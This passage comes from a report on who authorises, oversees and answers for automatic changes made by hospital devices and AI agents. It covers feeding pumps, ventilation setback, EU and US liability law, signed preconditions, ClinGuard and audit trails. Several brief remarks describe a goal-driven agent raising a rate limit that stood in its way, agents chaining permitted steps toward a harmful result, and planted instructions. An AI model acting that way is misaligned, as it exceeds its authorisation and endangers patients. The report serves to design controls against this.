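Now suppose a patient whose immune system is very weak after a bone-marrow transplant is sleeping in a protective room. Each hour the ventilation supplies 600 cubic metres of filtered air and removes 500, which keeps the corridor's air out. At two in the morning, after a sensor has detected no movement for half an hour, the building management system halves the supply to 300 but continues to remove 500, so the room draws in 200 cubic metres an hour from the corridor. At six, a nurse walks in and the airflow returns to normal. Ten days later, the patient has a fungal lung infection.

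A clinician was responsible for each stage of the feed. A physician decided on tube feeding, a dietitian ordered the volume and a nurse was in charge of the pump. All three names are in the record, and it was somebody's job to ask whether the patient could tolerate the rate.

In the airflow case, the physician ordered protective isolation, which determines the type of room but not its airflow settings. Nobody has a role equivalent to the dietitian's. The nurse may have a pressure gauge by the door, but she cannot adjust the fans, and the gauge had returned to normal by the time she came in. Facilities staff can adjust the fans, but their screen lists the room among several hundred and does not show the patient. Neither the physician, who knows that mould could kill this patient, nor the engineer, who can find out that the airflow fell, has both pieces of information.

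The contractor made a similar mistake in both cases when he left a default setting in the pump and copied a setback rule meant for offices into the ventilation software. A pump that can raise a feed by two-thirds without anyone's approval looks poorly designed, but a ventilation system that lets its owner choose when to reduce airflow provides what customers want. The ventilation system's maker can fairly say that no one should have used the function in this room.

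The hospital is the only party connected to everything in both cases, and it should be accountable for both. But the family would find it much harder to hold the hospital accountable for the airflow change than for the pump's rate. The pump ran at nearly 16 per cent over the protocol's ceiling, and the pneumonia followed within a day or so. In the airflow case, the infection took ten days to appear, and the spores could have come from a visitor, from building work or from before the patient was admitted. The family may never even learn that the airflow changed, because the rules require an order to change a patient's diet but not to change a room's airflow.

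### Negligence and defective products in the United States

An injured American patient can sue for negligence or product liability, both mainly under state law. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the harm. Courts compare the nurse's conduct with that of a reasonably careful nurse. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as not checking the pump's ceiling or not training staff. It is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, except when the contractor was performing a duty that the law does not let the hospital delegate.

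Iong reports a proposal to apply that exception to AI, so that a hospital would have a duty to provide safe care that it could not pass to a machine, however autonomous. The patient would then have a defendant able to pay damages, and the hospital would have a strong reason to vet and monitor its systems. The main argument against the proposal, according to Iong, is that hospitals afraid of liability might turn down technology that would help patients. Courts have not generally adopted the proposal.

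In a product claim, the patient must usually prove a defect in manufacture, design or warnings. The pump matched its design, so a claim about manufacture would fail. A claim about design might succeed if the maker could easily have required a nurse to confirm large increases. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, but this matters less when the software runs a physical pump. Iong also notes that if a system learns after sale, its developer can argue that the harmful behaviour was not in the product it sold.

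A maker's liability also depends partly on how its device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that the FDA had only cleared as equivalent to an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. A maker that takes the easier clearance route, as ART MEDICAL did with smARTrack, therefore has less protection from such claims.

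### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. As Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, the directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly covers AI and other software. By contrast, Lawton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that software supplied without hardware did not appear to count as a product in England.

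The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in May 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Two identical pumps on one ward could therefore fall under different laws if the hospital bought one a year later.

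Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The directive does not apply directly, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older national law.

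Patients will find claims easier to prove. Courts may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, and may presume that a defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. They may also presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The overnight feed would probably not count as an obvious malfunction, because the pump did what its designers intended. The family might do better to rely on the presumption for complex cases or to ask for documents. Under the German law, a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also order disclosure from suppliers and software companies that are not being sued, but their refusal does not create the presumption.

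Makers will also remain responsible for defects that arise while they still control a product. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German parliament's summary of the bill, gives software updates and connections to digital services as examples of such control. If a maker's update doubles a pump's catch-up ceiling, the maker cannot defend itself by saying that the pump was safe when it left the factory. A company that substantially changes someone else's product and puts it back on the market can become liable as its manufacturer. This could apply to a contractor who rewrites a controller's software, but probably not to someone who only chooses a setting that the maker provided.

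In many countries, a maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive lets member states exclude this defence. Reed Smith reports that Germany has kept it, except for genetic engineering, and that Finland will continue to exclude it. The maker of a learned controller might therefore escape liability in Germany for behaviour that no test could have revealed, but be liable for it in Finland.

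None of this helps the patient much if the ventilation software was sound and the contractor's setting was wrong. In that case no product was defective, so the patient has to prove negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Liability law applies after someone is hurt, whereas the EU AI Act is meant to prevent the harm. Iong notes that the Act classes most medical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, understand their limits, and override or stop them. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

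A nurse overseeing an automatic system must be able to notice that something is wrong and stop it. She does not have to approve every change, which would be impossible with a system that inflates a balloon 86 times a day. A hospital that names a night nurse as overseer of twelve pumps but gives her no view of their rates would not meet this requirement, and would leave her to be blamed for errors she could not see.

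These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act will not cover many controllers. It defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A thermostat, a proportional–integral loop and the pump's catch-up formula are therefore probably not AI in the legal sense, however much harm they can do. A learned policy that sets a patient's feed or insulin is AI. It is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before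 sale. Software that directs treatment will usually meet this test.

How an AI agent is regulated depends on its intended purpose. An agent sold to adjust tube feeds is very like a medical device, but a general-purpose agent that a ward manager connects to the ordering system does not start with that classification. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) describes a regulatory grey zone in which uncertified tools come to guide treatment through gradual changes in how staff work, without anyone deciding to deploy them. The Act partly addresses this by giving a provider's duties to any organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. A hospital could therefore take on a manufacturer's obligations because one manager connected an agent.

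A learned ventilation controller is also AI, but it is not normally a medical device. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. On an ordinary reading, this does not cover the airflow in a hospital room. Unless another safety law brings the controller within the Act's high-risk rules, the Act would not require anyone to oversee it, even where a change in airflow could kill the patient.

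## How hospitals authorise automatic changes in advance

If the law does not require anyone to oversee a controller, as is the case for those that manage the airflow in many patients' rooms, the hospital's permission is the main limit on what the controller may do. Even with a regulated feeding pump, someone at the hospital has to decide in advance how much the pump may change without approval.

### Confirmation, ranges and goals

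A hospital can require a clinician to confirm every change, let the controller act within an authorised range, or give the controller a goal and let it choose how to meet that goal.

A feed that has stopped for three hours might need to run at 75 mL an hour for the remaining 15 hours to reach the day's 1,500 mL. If the hospital requires confirmation, the pump displays the new rate and waits for a nurse to accept it. If she is busy for an hour and the feed stays off, the pump has to deliver the remaining 1,125 mL in 14 hours, at about 80 mL an hour. If the hospital has instead authorised automatic changes only up to 70 mL an hour, the pump restarts at once but delivers less than the full volume. Software instructed only to deliver 1,500 mL would run the feed at 75 mL an hour, or at 125 if the same pause had come late in the day. An AI agent with that goal and access to the orders might also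 raise a rate limit that prevented it from delivering the full volume.

A thermostat also has a goal, but only one way to reach it. When software has several ways, a goal alone authorises very little, as with the agent told to "improve nutrition". If a hospital also specifies which changes are allowed and how large they may be, it has in effect authorised a range with a target inside it. The practical choice at the bedside is therefore between confirmation and ranges.

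### The case for confirming each change

A nurse may know why a feed stopped when the pump lacks that information. Her approval also records who authorised the change, so there is less argument afterwards about who has to explain it.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical systems built on language models into four levels, from tools that explain medical terms to agents that plan and use other software. Even an agent at the top level only drafts an order and places it in a queue for a clinician to sign.

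AI can save clinicians time even when they must confirm its changes. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who develop, study or use healthcare AI in the United States. One described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes. The assistant cut the clinician's work from 15 minutes to five per patient, and the clinician reviewed the settings before they took effect.

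A controller that acts alone can also hide a patient's decline. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns that a device may keep a reading steady by changing the treatment, so the monitor's alarm never sounds and nobody has to adjust a dose by hand. For example, a controller might keep a bleeding patient's blood pressure at its target by repeatedly increasing a drug dose. If a nurse had to confirm each increase, the fifth request in an hour would give them a reason to check the patient.

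These are good arguments, but they assume that the nurse thinks about each request before she accepts it.

### The case for a range

Suppose a nurse oversees 12 pumps that each request approval once an hour, which makes 144 requests in a 12-hour shift. If one request in 500 is wrong, three shifts in four contain no wrong request. Pressing "accept" without reading does no harm on those shifts, so the habit is easy to learn. The FDA calls one part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to believe what an automatic system displays without checking it. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking what AI agents propose to do, points out that human review depends on attention and often leaves no structured record of the reasons for a decision.

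Some of the clearest figures on delay come from blood pressure control. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of intensive care nurses giving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The nurses took a median of 32 minutes to reach the goal, although their instructions let them change the dose every minute or two. In a separate randomised trial of such drugs, 68 to 69 per cent of hourly readings were outside the target range.

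Automatic control would not necessarily do better. Sriram and colleagues have tested their controller only in simulations, on a laboratory bench and in anaesthetised pigs. In the pigs, it kept blood pressure on target 94 per cent of the time with a drug that lowers pressure, but only 57 per cent with norepinephrine. The pigs were undergoing surgery, which confounds both figures. The researchers did not compare the controller with a human operator.

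The evidence from nutrition is more direct. In both the smART+ trial and the closed-loop insulin trial, automatic adjustment kept patients much closer to target than standard care did. But the automatic systems also used different sensors and rules from standard care, so neither trial isolates the effect of removing a confirmation step.

A range that is safe for a nurse to use may not be safe for software, which can make changes much more often. The FDA gives the example of a clinical study in which staff adjust an infusion once an hour according to a fixed table. If a controller applied the same table far more often, its maker would have to consider whether the study still supported that use. A rule that allows an increase of 20 mL an hour "if tolerated" is much riskier when software applies it every ten minutes than when a nurse applies it every four hours.

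A hospital can combine the two arrangements. It might let a pump adjust its own rate between 50 and 70 mL an hour and require a nurse's confirmation for anything higher. Nurses then get fewer requests and are more likely to pay attention to each one.

### One complete authorisation

A written authorisation for the feed in the example might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authoriser | The patient's dietitian, whom the medical staff have authorised to order diets |
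| Patient | One named patient, whose wristband staff scan at the pump |
| Setting | The rate of the tube feed, with a target of 1,500 mL from 8 a.m. to 8 a.m. |
| Range | 50 to 70 mL an hour, or a full stop, and never more than 1,500 mL in total |
| Largest step | 10 mL an hour in any one hour, counted from the last running rate |
| Required sensor state | Within the past five minutes, the sensors have shown the tube in place and no reflux; after any pause, a nurse has recorded that its cause was not intolerance |
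| Expiry | 8 a.m. the next day, or earlier if the patient leaves the unit or the order changes |
| Who may revoke | The dietitian, the responsible physician or the bedside nurse; only the dietitian or physician may renew or widen the authorisation |

The FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop devices consider limits on the amount delivered, the total over time and the rate of change. A feeding pump needs all of these. A pump limited only to 70 mL an hour could still deliver 1,680 mL in a day, and a daily limit alone would let it deliver most of the feed in a few hours. The daily total must also include what staff give by hand. If a nurse gives 200 mL by syringe while the pump is off and nobody enters it, a pump with a daily limit of 1,500 mL may bring the day's feed to 1,700 mL. The FDA therefore advises that a device returning to automatic mode prompt staff to enter any relevant treatment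 they gave in the meantime.

More people can revoke the authorisation than can grant it. If a nurse stops a feed unnecessarily, the patient misses some nutrition, which the dietitian can usually make up later, but someone who wrongly widens the range may cause an injury before anyone notices.

Now suppose staff stop the feed at 2 p.m. for a procedure and restart it at 5 p.m. The nurse records the reason, and the sensors show the tube in place. The pump would again have to run at 75 mL an hour to catch up, but the ceiling is 70. The step from 62.5 to 70 is within the limit, so the pump runs at 70 for the last 15 hours and delivers 1,050 mL. With the 375 mL from before the pause, the patient receives 1,425 mL, which is 75 mL short.

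The pump has kept to its authorisation but missed its target, and it must report this. It can calculate the shortfall at 5 p.m., so there is no reason to wait until morning. The FDA's examples of what a display should communicate include almost the same case, in which delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the objective. Once told, the dietitian can raise the ceiling, let the feed run for about an hour past 8 a.m., or accept the loss. A 5 per cent shortfall is minor on one day, but if it recurred every day for a week, the patient would miss 525 mL, more than a third of a day's feed.

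With this ceiling, a pause that begins at 2 p.m. can last just under two hours before the patient loses any volume. A hospital that regularly stops feeds for longer procedures will get many shortfall reports, and may decide that 70 is too low. The dietitian and the people who wrote the protocol should decide whether to raise the limit, and the pump should not exceed it unless they do.

The entry in the record has no effect on a pump whose own ceiling is still at the maker's default of 120. Staff have to enter the limit in the device and check that it works. The limit is safest in the part that delivers the feed. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* (Simalatsar, 2023) describes drug pumps in which a controller chooses the rate and the delivery mechanism checks it against physiological limits. The pump can still block a rate outside those limits if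 the controller miscalculates or an agent edits the controller's settings.

### What the FDA reviews before a device is sold

A hospital relies on the maker to have tested how the controller behaves, and in the United States the FDA reviews many of those tests before the device is sold. Its 2023 guidance applies to devices that adjust a bodily variable, such as blood glucose, using a sensor that measures the patient. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can satisfy the law in another way.

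The FDA wants each maker to consider how patients differ, what might disturb the controller, and what happens when a sensor or pump fails. It also recommends entrance criteria, meaning information the device must have about the patient before automatic control begins. If hospitals can adjust the device's limits, the maker should show that the device performs safely across the settings they can choose, such as a ceiling of 120 as well as one of 90. Where two loops may act on the same patient, the maker should study how they interact, for example when a feeding pump pauses and an insulin pump continues.

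For many of the details, the FDA recommends that makers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers that act on the body, or an equivalent method. Among other things, the 2020 edition covers how quickly and accurately a system responds, how developers analyse disturbances, and what the device does after a fault. These are engineering requirements and do not determine how much feed a particular patient should receive.

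A pump that only counts the volume it has delivered has no sensor on the patient, so on an ordinary reading its catch-up rule falls outside the FDA's definition. The pump is still a medical device. A system like smART+, which also responds to reflux, comes closer to meeting that definition. The guidance is less specific about learned policies. The FDA asks makers to describe the training data and explain how it represents the intended patients, but advises them to discuss the design and testing of machine-learning controllers with the agency individually.

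Makers often change a device's software after it goes on sale. A maker of AI-enabled software can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Wu and colleagues explain that the maker has to list the authorised changes to the model and data before shipping the product. The plan limits changes to the controller's code, as an authorised range limits changes to its settings.

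A change that the FDA has accepted can still disrupt a hospital's arrangements. The Babyleo update, for example, changed how Kangaroo Mode interacted with a process that hospitals had approved. An authorisation should therefore name the software version, and the hospital should retest the authorised limits after an update.

### What hospital committees decide

The FDA judges a device for its intended patients in general, but a hospital has to decide whether the device suits its own wards, staff and protocols. CMS already requires the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy to approve standing orders, so they are the natural people to approve an automatic change that replaces a nurse acting under one.

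The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued broader guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, which develops standards for the field. Wu and colleagues report that this and similar guidance call for governance structures, privacy and security controls, continuing monitoring, and management of risk and bias. These recommendations give a hospital reason to form a committee, but the committee still has to settle details that could injure patients if set wrongly, such as whether a pump's upper limit is 90 or 120.

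A simple test of the pumps before they reach the ward would help more than a general statement of principles. A technician could run a pump with water, pause it for four hours and read the rate when it restarts. This would have exposed both the catch-up rule and the wrong ceiling in the earlier case of the patient who inhaled feed. The committee could also ask who is allowed to change the ceiling, and require a second person to check any increase.

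### Who approves the building's software

Some closed loops hold a physical quantity, such as pressure, at a setpoint. Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, a commentary on the FDA's draft guidance, that the patient becomes part of the loop when the controlled quantity comes from the patient's body. An incubator includes the baby in its loop in skin mode and controls only the air in air mode, but it is a medical device in both. A building management system measures rooms and ducts, and it usually does not go through device review because its makers do not normally sell it to treat patients.

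CMS makes the hospital responsible for proper ventilation but does not require anyone in particular to approve the software that controls it. A facilities manager should not approve the software alone, because she may not know which patients are in the rooms.

A sensible solution is to give formal authority to the group that ASHE wants to plan setback, which includes surgeons, infection control staff and facilities staff. Their authorisation could look much like the one for the pump. It might allow the system to reduce airflow in listed operating rooms from 20 air changes an hour to 6, but only while the surgical schedule and the sensors both show that the room is empty and the pressure stays above its minimum. It would expire after a year or after any software update, and the infection control officer could revoke it at any time. Protective rooms for transplant patients would not be listed,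 so a patient who slept without moving could not trigger a reduction.

### Accounts for AI agents

Hospitals can limit a pump by entering a number in it, but to limit an AI agent they have to control what its account can do. The agent needs an identity separate from any clinician's, permissions that cover only its task, and an expiry date.

Suppose a dietitian wants an agent to find patients who are falling behind on their feeds. The hospital could give the agent its own account, which would let it read one ward's feeding records and draft changes to orders, but not sign them, and which would close at the end of her shift. If she lets the agent use her login instead, it can do everything she can, including signing a new order for any of her patients, even though nobody decided to give it such broad authority.

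Running AI agents under clinicians' logins appears to be common. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the Imprivata survey, 35 per cent of organisations ran agents in clinical workflows under clinicians' identities, 46 per cent used a mixture of clinicians' identities and separate service accounts, and only 16 per cent used service accounts alone.

These figures come from a vendor, Imprivata, whose report ends with a sales pitch. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed the 250 leaders, all in the United States. Brinsa notes that the report does not give the response rate, the questionnaire or how the firm recruited participants. In the fuller wording he gives for the best-known result, 72 per cent of the leaders said that deployment without formal IT approval happened "at least occasionally". The figure is therefore a share of leaders, not the share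 of tools that lack approval.

Appointing a dedicated AI leader may not prevent unapproved deployment. Where a chief AI officer oversaw AI strategy, 73 per cent of organisations reported unapproved deployment, compared with 54 per cent where a chief information officer did and 44 per cent where a chief information security officer did. The survey report suggests that dedicated AI leaders may find more of it, a plausible explanation that the figures cannot rule out.

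Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical and growth officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time. He has a commercial reason to recommend this, but the advice is sound.

### The note-taker that outlasted its permission

In September 2024, an Otter agent recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital because a former physician's invitation was still active. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes the incident, based on the hospital's report. The physician had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy. When he left the hospital in June 2023, the organiser did not remove him from the recurring invitation. Fifteen months later he installed Otter on his own device. The tool found the invitation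 in his calendar, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. Participants learned of the recording when the summary arrived by email.

In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa writes that the physician did not attend, but his agent did. "Agent" is a generous term for the tool, which seems to have followed a fairly fixed routine of joining, transcribing and sending. The tool did not have to break in, because the physician's access had never been removed after he left his job and no longer had a reason for it.

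The hospital then blocked such tools on its own network, but this would probably not have stopped the recording, since the former physician's account was outside the hospital. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly. One is an audit of how the hospital ends access when people leave, including access to calendar invitations. The other is a virtual lobby for every online meeting about patients, where the host must approve each participant. This confirmation step is useful because hosts see few requests and can recognise most of the names.

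The commissioner's office also criticised how the hospital tried to get the recording deleted. The hospital had directed the physician to ask Otter to delete it, and he did not respond. As the custodian of the information, the hospital should have made the request itself. Similarly, a hospital should be able to disable any agent on its systems without waiting for the person who installed it.

### Signed preconditions

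Even an agent with its own narrow account can take a permitted action at the wrong moment. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes checking the facts that make an action safe each time the agent wants to take it. The method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. For a prescription, it works as follows:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A central hub issues a random identifier for that action and lists the evidence it requires.
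2. The agent collects statements from independent sources, such as the patient's record, a drug-interaction service and a licence register. Each source signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses unless the rule permits the action.
4. If the rule permits it, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a pass for that action alone.

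To raise a tube feed, an agent might need signed confirmation from the ordering system that the ceiling is 70, from the tube's sensor that the tube is in place, and from the nursing record that the patient has not vomited since the last check. The agent cannot forge this evidence because it does not have the sources' signing keys, and it cannot reuse yesterday's evidence because the identifier would be wrong.

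Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the method has limits. A signature proves where a statement came from, not that it is true. An incubator's loose probe could sign a false reading of 33 °C, and the hub would accept it. A fact can also change after the source signs it, so evidence about vomiting would need to expire within minutes. The hub cannot check whether the action serves the clinician's purpose, and an agent could reach a harmful result through steps that are each allowed. For example, twelve increases of 5 mL an hour might all pass unless the rule also limits their total. Collecting the evidence also takes too long for a balloon that has to inflate within seconds. The published software is a proof of concept.

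### ClinGuard

Wu and colleagues at Duke University designed ClinGuard for coordinating care, such as finding a place for a patient in a nursing facility. A language model proposes each action but cannot carry it out, and separate software with fixed rules decides whether the action may proceed. The rules check privacy and permissions, whether each claim has a source, whether the action fits the hospital's policies, whether anything is missing, and who is responsible for the action. The software then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, blocks it or refers it to a person.

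ClinGuard also limits how much the agent may do. At level 0 it only drafts actions, at level 1 a person must approve each one, and at level 2 it may carry out defined, low-risk administrative tasks. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. If near-misses or delays increase, the system lowers the level automatically. It also treats an approval rate that climbs to 100 per cent as a possible fault. This is a sensible precaution, and hospitals could apply it to human reviewers too.

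In laboratory tests, Wu and colleagues planted faults in proposals and counted an interception only if the expected check caught the fault and did not also flag the unaltered version. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1 per cent of 1,000 faults in synthetic patient records and 87.4 per cent of 500 in records from real hospital patients. In the synthetic records, it intercepted four of the five kinds of fault at least 99 per cent of the time. The rate for the fifth kind, missing documents, was 56.5 per cent because some unaltered proposals also lacked a required document. The checks added about a tenth of a second to transactions that typically took around 25 seconds.

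The results are encouraging as a test of the software, but the researchers chose faults that ClinGuard's rules were meant to catch. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the results are weak evidence of how often ClinGuard would let a correct action through. Nobody has tested it in live care, but Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke in which hospital units would begin at level 0 and move to level 1, with a person approving every action that affects an outside organisation.

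### Why clinical agents remain tightly bounded

Nearly everyone Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed between August and December 2025 said that clinical AI systems still needed human oversight. One interviewee called the systems "0% autonomous". A professor of biomedical engineering gave liability as one reason, saying that a surgeon may not trust a tool because the surgeon is "on the hook" for the result. The head of a healthcare AI company said that society had no suitable framework for letting a system that is sometimes wrong act alone when the stakes are high.

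Agents could also be inconsistent. A professor of medicine described asking a group of agents which clinical trials a patient could join, and getting four trials on one attempt and none on another. Several interviewees said there was no known way yet to measure whether an agent was safe, especially when several agents worked together. Agents had made more progress in billing, scheduling and insurance approvals, where mistakes are less likely to injure anyone. This may explain why 28 per cent of organisations in the Imprivata survey had agents in production while the interviewees saw almost no clinical autonomy.

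The study had only 20 participants, some of them recruited through other participants' contacts. Most were researchers, developers or executives, and the participant list describes only two as clinical end users. The study is therefore better evidence of why people in the field limit agents than of what happens on wards.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings, but their conclusion does not cover all automatic control. Hospitals can let devices such as smART+ and closed-loop insulin pumps make changes within a set range because engineers can test how the devices respond. One interviewee said that clinicians "want determinism", meaning the same output from the same information, which a pump with a fixed rule can provide but an agent built on a language model usually cannot. Until hospitals have another way to predict what an agent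 will do, it is reasonable to require a signature for each clinical action, provided that the person signing has time to read what they are approving.

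## Records that show what a controller did

A hospital needs an audit trail to check whether a controller stayed within its set limits. The trail records who or what changed a setting, when, the old and new values, and on what authority. It must be protected so that no person or system involved in a change can rewrite the record. For example, an AI agent that can edit orders should not have permission to edit the log of its own actions.

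### What an audit trail must contain

In the overnight feeding case, a nurse restarted a pump after a four-hour pause for vomiting, and the pump ran at 104 mL an hour although the protocol's ceiling was 90. A complete record of that change might contain the following:

| Item | Entry for the overnight feed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and device | The patient's wristband number and the pump's serial number | Whose treatment changed? |
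| Source of the change | The pump's catch-up function, after a nurse pressed restart | Did a person or the software choose the new rate? |
| Old and new value | 62.5 to 104 mL an hour | Did the change stay within the limits? |
| Time | 2 a.m., with the date of the last clock check | Was the permission in force, and who was on duty? |
| Readings used | 875 mL delivered, 625 mL left, six hours remaining | What information did the controller act on? |
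| Software version and settings | The version number, and a configured ceiling of 120 | Which rule and limits produced the rate? |
| Authority relied on | The order for 1,500 mL and the catch-up protocol | Who allowed such a change, and on what conditions? |
| Human response | The nurse recorded vomiting at 10 p.m.; nobody confirmed the new rate | Did anyone know of a problem, or accept or stop the change? |

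An investigator could use these entries without relying on anyone's memory. They show that the rate was over the protocol's ceiling and that the patient had been vomiting, either of which made the change unauthorised. The investigator could also trace the configured ceiling of 120 to the contractor who left it there. If the log held only the rate and the time, the investigator would know that the feed ran at 104 mL an hour, but not whether anyone had allowed it.

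The readings should also cover some time before the change. When an incubator's probe comes loose, the log might record the baby's skin temperature as 33 °C, and someone who saw only that reading could think the baby was cold. A drop from 36.5 to 33 °C within a minute or two suggests a loose probe, because skin rarely cools that fast in a warm incubator.

Anyone can check the pump's arithmetic by dividing 625 mL by six hours. To repeat a learned policy's calculation, engineers need the exact version of the policy and the original readings. An AI agent may act differently on a second run, so the hospital has to keep the agent's instructions, the material it read and every command it issued. Those records may also show whether an outsider planted an instruction.

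Many infusion pumps already log each alert and what the clinician did about it, according to *How Can We Tell How "Smart" Our Infusion Pumps Are?* from APSF, an American anaesthesia safety foundation. A change that triggers no alert leaves no such entry, so the log should also record what the screen displayed. An investigator would then know what the nurse could see.

### Why hospitals struggle to assemble it

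Records of what a controller did are usually spread across several systems. The pump keeps its own log, which equipment technicians may need the maker's software to read. Orders and nursing notes are in the patient record. Airflow readings are in the building management system, where facilities staff or a contractor manage them.

In the case of the transplant patient, the building's log might record that air flowed into a certain room from two until six in the morning, but it would not name the patient. Someone would need a reason to check the log against the record of who was in which bed. CMS requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, but its rules set no minimum period for airflow readings. If the building's software overwrites the readings after 30 days, they will not be available to investigate a complaint the family makes after 60.

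Pump logs can also be hard to match to patients. Ni, Lingren and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information*, tried to link pump records to orders in a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati. A valid patient number, a drug name or both were missing from 29 per cent of the pump records in one year they studied and 34 per cent in the other. Staff typed patient numbers by hand, and some had entered the patient's name or the hospital visit number instead.

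A direct link between the pump and the patient record avoids much of this. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a two-way connection in which a nurse scans a barcode, the order's settings appear on the pump for her to accept, and the pump automatically sends its data back to the record. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommended such links for intravenous pumps in 2020. Staff must still enter settings by hand in emergencies and when the system is down, so the records may be least reliable when treatment is changing rapidly.

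### Seven minutes at a shift change

Suppose a day nurse hands over to a night nurse at 7 p.m. The patient vomits at 7:01, and the night nurse enters this in the patient record, whose clock is correct. At 7:04 the pump raises the feed from 60 to 70 mL an hour, which it is permitted to do only while the patient is tolerating the feed. The increase is therefore unauthorised, and it happens on the night nurse's shift.

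The pump's clock is seven minutes slow, so its log records the 7:04 rate increase at 6:57. An investigator who combines the two records will conclude that the rate rose during the day nurse's shift. The increase will also look authorised, because it will seem to have happened before the patient vomited, and it may look like the cause of the vomiting, although it came afterwards.

Clock errors of this size are common. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2024c* (2024), part of a standard for medical images, puts the usual error of a computer's battery-powered clock at 5 to 10 minutes. MD PnP's *Device Clock Synchronization*, a page written in about 2012 by a US research programme, says that staff typically set medical devices' clocks by hand twice a year. The clocks drift in between. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which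 a video camera and a hospital server drifted apart by about half a second an hour. A pump drifting at that rate would be seven minutes out in about five weeks.

An older survey of 1,700 devices at four leading American hospitals found much larger clock errors. Only 3 per cent had the correct time, and 20 per cent were at least half an hour out, according to RAPS's *Will EMRs Drive Adoption of New Software Synchronization Abilities?* (2012). Hospitals have since connected many more devices to networks, but Goodwin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many devices still could not synchronise their clocks over a network.

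Network Time Foundation's *Time and Medical Care* tells a second-hand story about a defibrillator whose clock was fast. Staff shocked a patient's heart back into rhythm at about 2:15 p.m., but the defibrillator recorded 2:26. Lawyers asked why the patient had waited 11 minutes for treatment, until someone discovered the clock error.

An investigator can sometimes correct the times by finding an event that both systems recorded. If the patient record has a wristband scan at 5:30 and the pump has the same scan at 5:23, adding seven minutes to the pump's entries restores the true order. Synchronising every device with one master clock is better. A technician who corrects a wrong clock should first write down how many minutes off it was, because otherwise nobody can correct the older entries.

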